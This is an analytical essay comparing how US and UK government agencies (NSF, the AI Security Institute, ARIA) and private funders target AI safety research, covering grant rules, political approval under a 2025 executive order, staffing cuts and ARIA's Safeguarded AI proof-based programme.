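A foundation can rewrite its terms at any time, while a government agency has to work within grant regulations, yearly budgets and ministers' decisions. People disagree about how much these constraints limit the research an agency can target.

One view is that public rules make calls broad and slow. Officials have to invite everyone eligible, judge the proposals by criteria fixed in advance and fit the call to ministers' current priorities. A call on one narrow question might look like a favour to the few laboratories that study it, so officials write a wider one. Reviewers then settle on proposals that nobody objects to. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, acknowledges NSF's reputation as a well-run agency but argues that it favours overly conservative research and imposes too much bureaucracy.

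The other view is that governments can target research when they choose to. The rules mostly cover how an agency chooses which proposals to fund, and the agency still decides the subject. If a public call is vague, the officials either wanted a broad field or didn't know what to ask for.

### What US grant regulations require

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notices of funding opportunities* requires US agencies to publish a notice for any grant they plan to compete openly, meaning one they have not directed at particular applicants. Agencies should normally accept applications for at least 60 days, and for less than 30 only in urgent circumstances.

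These rules don't restrict a call's subject. NSF could publish a call on a single question, such as whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, as long as every eligible researcher could apply. The minimum time a call must stay open isn't much of a burden either. The AI Safety Fund kept its biosecurity and cybersecurity calls open for 63 days, even though the regulation didn't apply to it.

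The regulation makes it harder for staff to help individual applicants. An agency may give advice before people apply, but it must make that advice widely available, for example by publishing its answers to questions. A US agency would therefore probably find it hard to copy AISI, whose research sponsors worked privately with shortlisted applicants on their full proposals.

Agencies must also run a merit review for grants where they choose the recipients, unless a statute prohibits it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal agency review of merit of proposals*, the agency assesses applications against its own written standards and looks for the recipients most likely to achieve the programme's objectives. The agency writes both the standards and the objectives, so it can make them as narrow as it likes.

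#### NSF's two criteria

NSF has less freedom than the regulation allows, because its reviewers must judge every proposal on intellectual merit and broader impacts, two criteria approved by the agency's governing body, the National Science Board. A proposal must satisfy both.

Judging proposals on intellectual merit puts some safety research at a disadvantage. Suppose a team offers to run an existing test for dangerous biological knowledge on 20 new models. The results could be very useful to governments but would add little to scientific understanding, so reviewers might mark the proposal down. A private fund can pay for such routine testing more easily.

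The broader impacts criterion is much less restrictive. NSF's examples range from public scientific literacy to national security and economic competitiveness, and most safety researchers could claim at least one of them. Every project must meet the two standing criteria, but NSF can still target a call quite precisely by adding criteria for a particular programme, as it did for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

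#### The chain of approval

Only a grants officer can commit NSF's money, so no single official can both choose a project and fund it, and a programme officer's encouragement has no legal force. NSF warned that researchers who hired staff before a grants officer had signed did so at their own risk.

These checks take time, but private funders are not necessarily faster. NSF announced its first safety awards eight months after publishing the call, while the AI Safety Fund took almost 13 months.

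### Political appointees join the process

President Trump's Executive Order 14332 of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), requires senior political appointees or people they designate to approve each agency's calls and review its awards before the agency issues them. They must use their "independent judgment" and may not routinely defer to expert reviewers. NSF's 2023 description of its approval process did not mention political appointees. Reviewers' advice was never binding at NSF, but a scientist, engineer or educator on the staff weighed it.

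The order also affects which topics can be funded, because grants must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". It doesn't mention AI safety, so the prospects of a safety call depend on how an appointee interprets those priorities. Research on AI disinformation looks particularly exposed, because the order criticises NSF for funding "AI-powered social media censorship tools". A US team that proposed a study like the Alan Turing Institute's on AI disinformation during emergencies might struggle to persuade an appointee that its work was different.

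Other parts of the order could help newcomers. Under the order, agencies should spread grants across a broad range of recipients instead of "repeat players" and, all else being equal, prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates. A new safety non-profit with a small office might benefit from both provisions.

The greatest risk is that grants will end early. The order requires agencies to include a term in new grants that lets them end the funding "for convenience", including when a project no longer advances the agency's priorities. Agencies are also supposed to add this term to existing grants, as far as the law permits. Georgia Tech's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant, which began under President Biden, runs until September 2027, so a change of priorities could in principle cut it short.

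#### The argument over the proposed rule

In May 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) proposed grant rules that would put much of this into regulation. *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) argues that grant spending has grown much faster than oversight and that many programmes have drifted from the purposes Congress authorised. It cites a Senate committee report that counted 27% of NSF's new grants in 2024 as supporting diversity initiatives or other "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021.

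Elected governments have a legitimate claim to set priorities for public money, but the 27% figure is weak evidence about what NSF's scientists were studying. NSF's list of broader impacts began with the participation of women and other underrepresented groups, so an engineer studying power grids had good reason to include a paragraph about diversity.

Critics are more concerned about who would make the decisions. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) warns that appointees could override independent reviewers and that control over spending would shift from Congress to the executive. AIBS represents biologists, who depend heavily on these grants, but opposition is much wider. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports threats of litigation and almost half a million responses to the proposal.

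Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF had started to align its grant policies with the proposal but has stopped for now. The 2025 order still applies without the new rule.

### NSF has fewer people to write calls

A funder can only target a gap if someone on its staff knows about it. NSF has cut its workforce by 30% and its number of solicitations from 200 to 100, according to AERA's *NSF Updates*. AIP reported that NSF also planned to reduce its "rotators", working scientists who join the agency for a few years, from nearly 400 to about 70. Rotators are particularly useful in a field like AI safety, where knowledge from five years ago is of limited help.

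Halving the number of calls also tends to make the remaining ones broader, since the same sciences must fit into fewer documents. NSF could still write a separate call for AI safety, but the subject would have to compete with every other for one of the remaining places. NSF's leaders chose to reduce the number of calls to simplify applications and reduce work for programme officers, and no federal grant regulation requires the reduction.

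Eos' *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions* describes a plan to remove the divisions within all eight NSF directorates. Division directors acted on programme officers' recommendations in the 2023 safety call, so other managers would have to take over that step. Under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), a full proposal has needed only two reviewers since December 2025, and one of them can be an NSF employee. Programme officers had usually sought three to ten outside opinions. The change should save time, but it gives each reviewer's opinion more weight.

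NSF is likely to make about 6,100 new grants in the 2026 financial year, 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024, according to 文 (2026), *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*. There were two main reasons for the drop. NSF had placed $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget in a central account that its core programmes could not use. It had also begun to pay most grants in full at the start instead of in yearly instalments, which uses more of this year's money on each project. Paying in full protects researchers from future budget cuts, though not from termination.

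An NSF employee said most of the $1 billion was for Grand Research Challenges in fields such as AI and advanced materials. If so, NSF is concentrating a ninth of its budget on subjects its leaders have chosen, which suggests that federal rules do not prevent targeting. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), the official performing the director's duties promised that when NSF gives direction, it will "specify the objective, never the method". This is close to the lesson from the Air Force and medical studies, that funders should name the problem and leave the solution to researchers.

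Safe Learning-Enabled Systems might narrowly pass Stone's test, since applicants could choose between mathematical and empirical methods. Stone also wants to try "Golden Tickets", which let one reviewer champion a proposal that a panel would not agree on. This is a partial concession to critics like Faherty, and it shows that NSF can loosen its review process without waiting for Congress.

Congress has had limited success in steering NSF. Congress said that no research directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 budget, but all six older directorates have fallen further than that, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. Together they lost 16% in two years.

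### Competition by default in Britain

Under the UK government's grants standard, GovS 015, and its supporting guidance, departments should award grants through competition by default. Officials can award a grant directly if they justify the exception and get it approved. Each scheme also needs a business case and a responsible senior official, and the Treasury must approve novel or contentious spending.

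Like the American regulations, these requirements restrict a funder's choice of recipient more than its choice of subject. A department can run a competition on one narrow risk if it can explain why the public should pay for the work. AISI ran all three of its grant programmes as competitions, but it wrote the priorities and also chose the winners of the Systemic Safety Grants.

AISI was part of the science ministry when it ran these programmes, so, unlike an independent foundation, it had to fit its spending to the ministry's budget and priorities. Parliament also approves spending one financial year at a time, and departments can carry only limited amounts into the next. This discourages officials from starting a three-year project with money they must spend by March.

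The Alignment Project's other funders could pay for longer projects than AISI could, which partly made up for AISI's limits. But they can't guarantee that AISI will have the staff or approval to run another competition, and the planned second round did not open in 2026.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said at the time that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

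The new language appeared in a grant programme within three weeks. When the UK government launched the Challenge Fund, it said the money reinforced the institute's "renewed security focus" and would help researchers "strengthen UK defences". The government also promised more adoption of AI, higher productivity and economic growth. This growth language predated the institute's new name, as Peter Kyle had used it in October 2024 to announce the Systemic Safety Grants.

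The press release is limited evidence of what AISI aimed to fund, because governments write press releases partly to persuade voters and the Treasury. AISI did not score Challenge Fund applicants on economic growth, and two of the fund's four priorities, alignment and control, were standard topics in AI safety. Five months after changing its name, AISI launched the Alignment Project, its largest grant programme, on a subject with no obvious short-term benefit to the British economy.

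The change probably mattered more for research near the edge of the institute's remit. Suppose a sociologist wanted to study whether AI systems that screen job applicants discriminate against disabled people. She could have applied to the Challenge Fund, which welcomed unlisted topics. But after ministers said the institute would not focus on bias, she might reasonably have decided not to spend two weeks on a proposal. Political direction can narrow a call without changing its rules, and the effect is hard to measure because people who don't apply leave no record.

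#### What the October 2026 plan gives to grants

The government's AI plan of October 2026 lists no separate funding for AISI research grants. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), AISI's £120 million is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. AISI could use some of it for grants, and another programme the size of the Alignment Project's first round would take less than a quarter of the money, even if AISI funded it alone. But the published breakdown does not require AISI to run one.

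Ministers were much more specific about other subjects. They set aside £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory and another £65 million to track dangerous pathogens and develop medical countermeasures. They allocated £25 million to a challenge fund for British innovators in AI and cybersecurity, and £10 million a year to research on how AI affects jobs and industry. These allocations show that a government can aim money at a narrow risk when ministers care about it. They also suggest that ministers prefer to fund national laboratories and British companies, while academics who study alignment depend on AISI opening another call.

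### ARIA and a programme built around one approach

Parliament created ARIA, one of the partners in the multi-agent call, in 2022 to fund ambitious research that might well fail. It exempted the agency from freedom of information requests and many procurement rules. Ministers provide ARIA's budget, but they can direct it only on national security, and they can't dissolve it during its first ten years. Its programme directors, specialists on limited terms, choose the topics and design the programmes.

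One of the results is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by David Dalrymple, its founding director. Passing a series of tests does not prove that an AI system will always behave well. Safeguarded AI therefore aims to produce three things that people can check:

- a "world model", which describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to what it does
- a specification, which states what must or must not happen
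- a "proof certificate", an argument that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right

For example, an AI controller might decide how much electricity each power station should produce. The world model would describe how the grid responds, and the specification might require the voltage to stay within certain limits. Finding a proof that the controller always meets the specification could take an enormous amount of computing, but checking a finished proof should be quick, so engineers would not have to trust the AI that found it. They would still have to trust the world model, a weakness shared by the guarantees NSF asked for.

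ARIA split this plan into technical areas. ARIA's *Funded projects* explains that the theory teams had to define the languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. They were to produce a single document about as long as a dissertation. Other teams would build the software platform, consider how people and institutions would use the tools, and work on applications.

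ARIA's call was the most specific in this comparison. NSF also wanted rigorous evidence of safety, but it let each team choose its own system and method. ARIA chose the general method and looked for people who could supply the missing parts. It funded at least 18 theory projects, many in branches of mathematics that few AI researchers know, such as category theory, the study of how structures relate and combine. ARIA was flexible about recipients, who included two independent researchers and teams at universities in Pisa and Tallinn, none of whom could have led a Systemic Safety Grant.

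This design should produce projects that fit together, whereas 18 unrelated grants might have produced 18 incompatible languages. But if the underlying approach is wrong, most of the money goes towards the same mistake. The Air Force got poor results from specifying a product, which is a reason to be wary of ARIA's method, although the Air Force was not trying to assemble parts from different teams.

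#### Did ARIA need its legal freedoms?

ARIA partly supports both views. It is a public agency that targets research more precisely than most foundations do, but Parliament had to pass a special law to create it.

ARIA's exemptions from freedom of information and procurement rules don't seem to explain its narrow targeting. Information requests take up staff time, and procurement rules affect how an agency buys things, but neither prevents it from choosing a narrow topic. NSF could have published a call for mathematical languages for safety proofs under ordinary federal regulations. ARIA's targeting seems to come from having a director with a large budget, a definite theory of what was missing and several years to pursue it. The agency's protection from ministers matters mostly because it makes those years more secure.

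### Which constraints actually bind

| Constraint | Limits topic? | Limits choice of recipient? | Limits speed? | Limits continuity? | Does a private funder escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: published, open calls | No | Yes | Slightly | No | Yes |
| US: merit review and NSF's two criteria | Slightly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, though most use reviewers anyway |
| US: approval by political appointees | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
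| NSF: fewer staff and calls | Yes, by making calls broader | No | Probably | Yes | No, it can also run short of staff |
| UK: competition by default | No | Yes | Slightly | No | Yes |
| UK: annual budgets | No | No | Yes, by rushing projects | Yes | Mostly |
| UK: ministers' priorities and approval | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes, but its donors have priorities too |

The permanent rules on competition and review barely limit what a government funder can aim at. They mainly stop officials from choosing a recipient in advance. A private funder can choose one in advance, as the AI Safety Fund did in its first round, and this is an advantage when only one or two teams can build a particular test.

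Political decisions affect topics much more than public rules do, but they don't reliably make calls broader. In Britain, political direction discouraged research on bias but also produced £165 million for biosecurity. When ministers favour a researcher's subject, the government may be a more focused funder than any foundation, though perhaps only until the ministers change.

Public calls can also be fast. AISI's two completed competitions took roughly six to seven months from opening to results, faster than the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences had not published the winners of its main 2026 call four months after the deadline.

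Governments look weakest on continuity. NSF ran both safety rounds it had promised and then archived the programme. AISI announced later phases of two programmes, but those phases apparently never opened. Of the four funders, only Schmidt Sciences has kept a safety programme going through several successive calls, and it depends on one wealthy couple rather than a legislature.

A large project funded privately by Schmidt can also lose its next yearly payment if it makes poor progress. But under the 2025 order, an NSF project that is going well could still lose its grant because the agency's priorities have changed.
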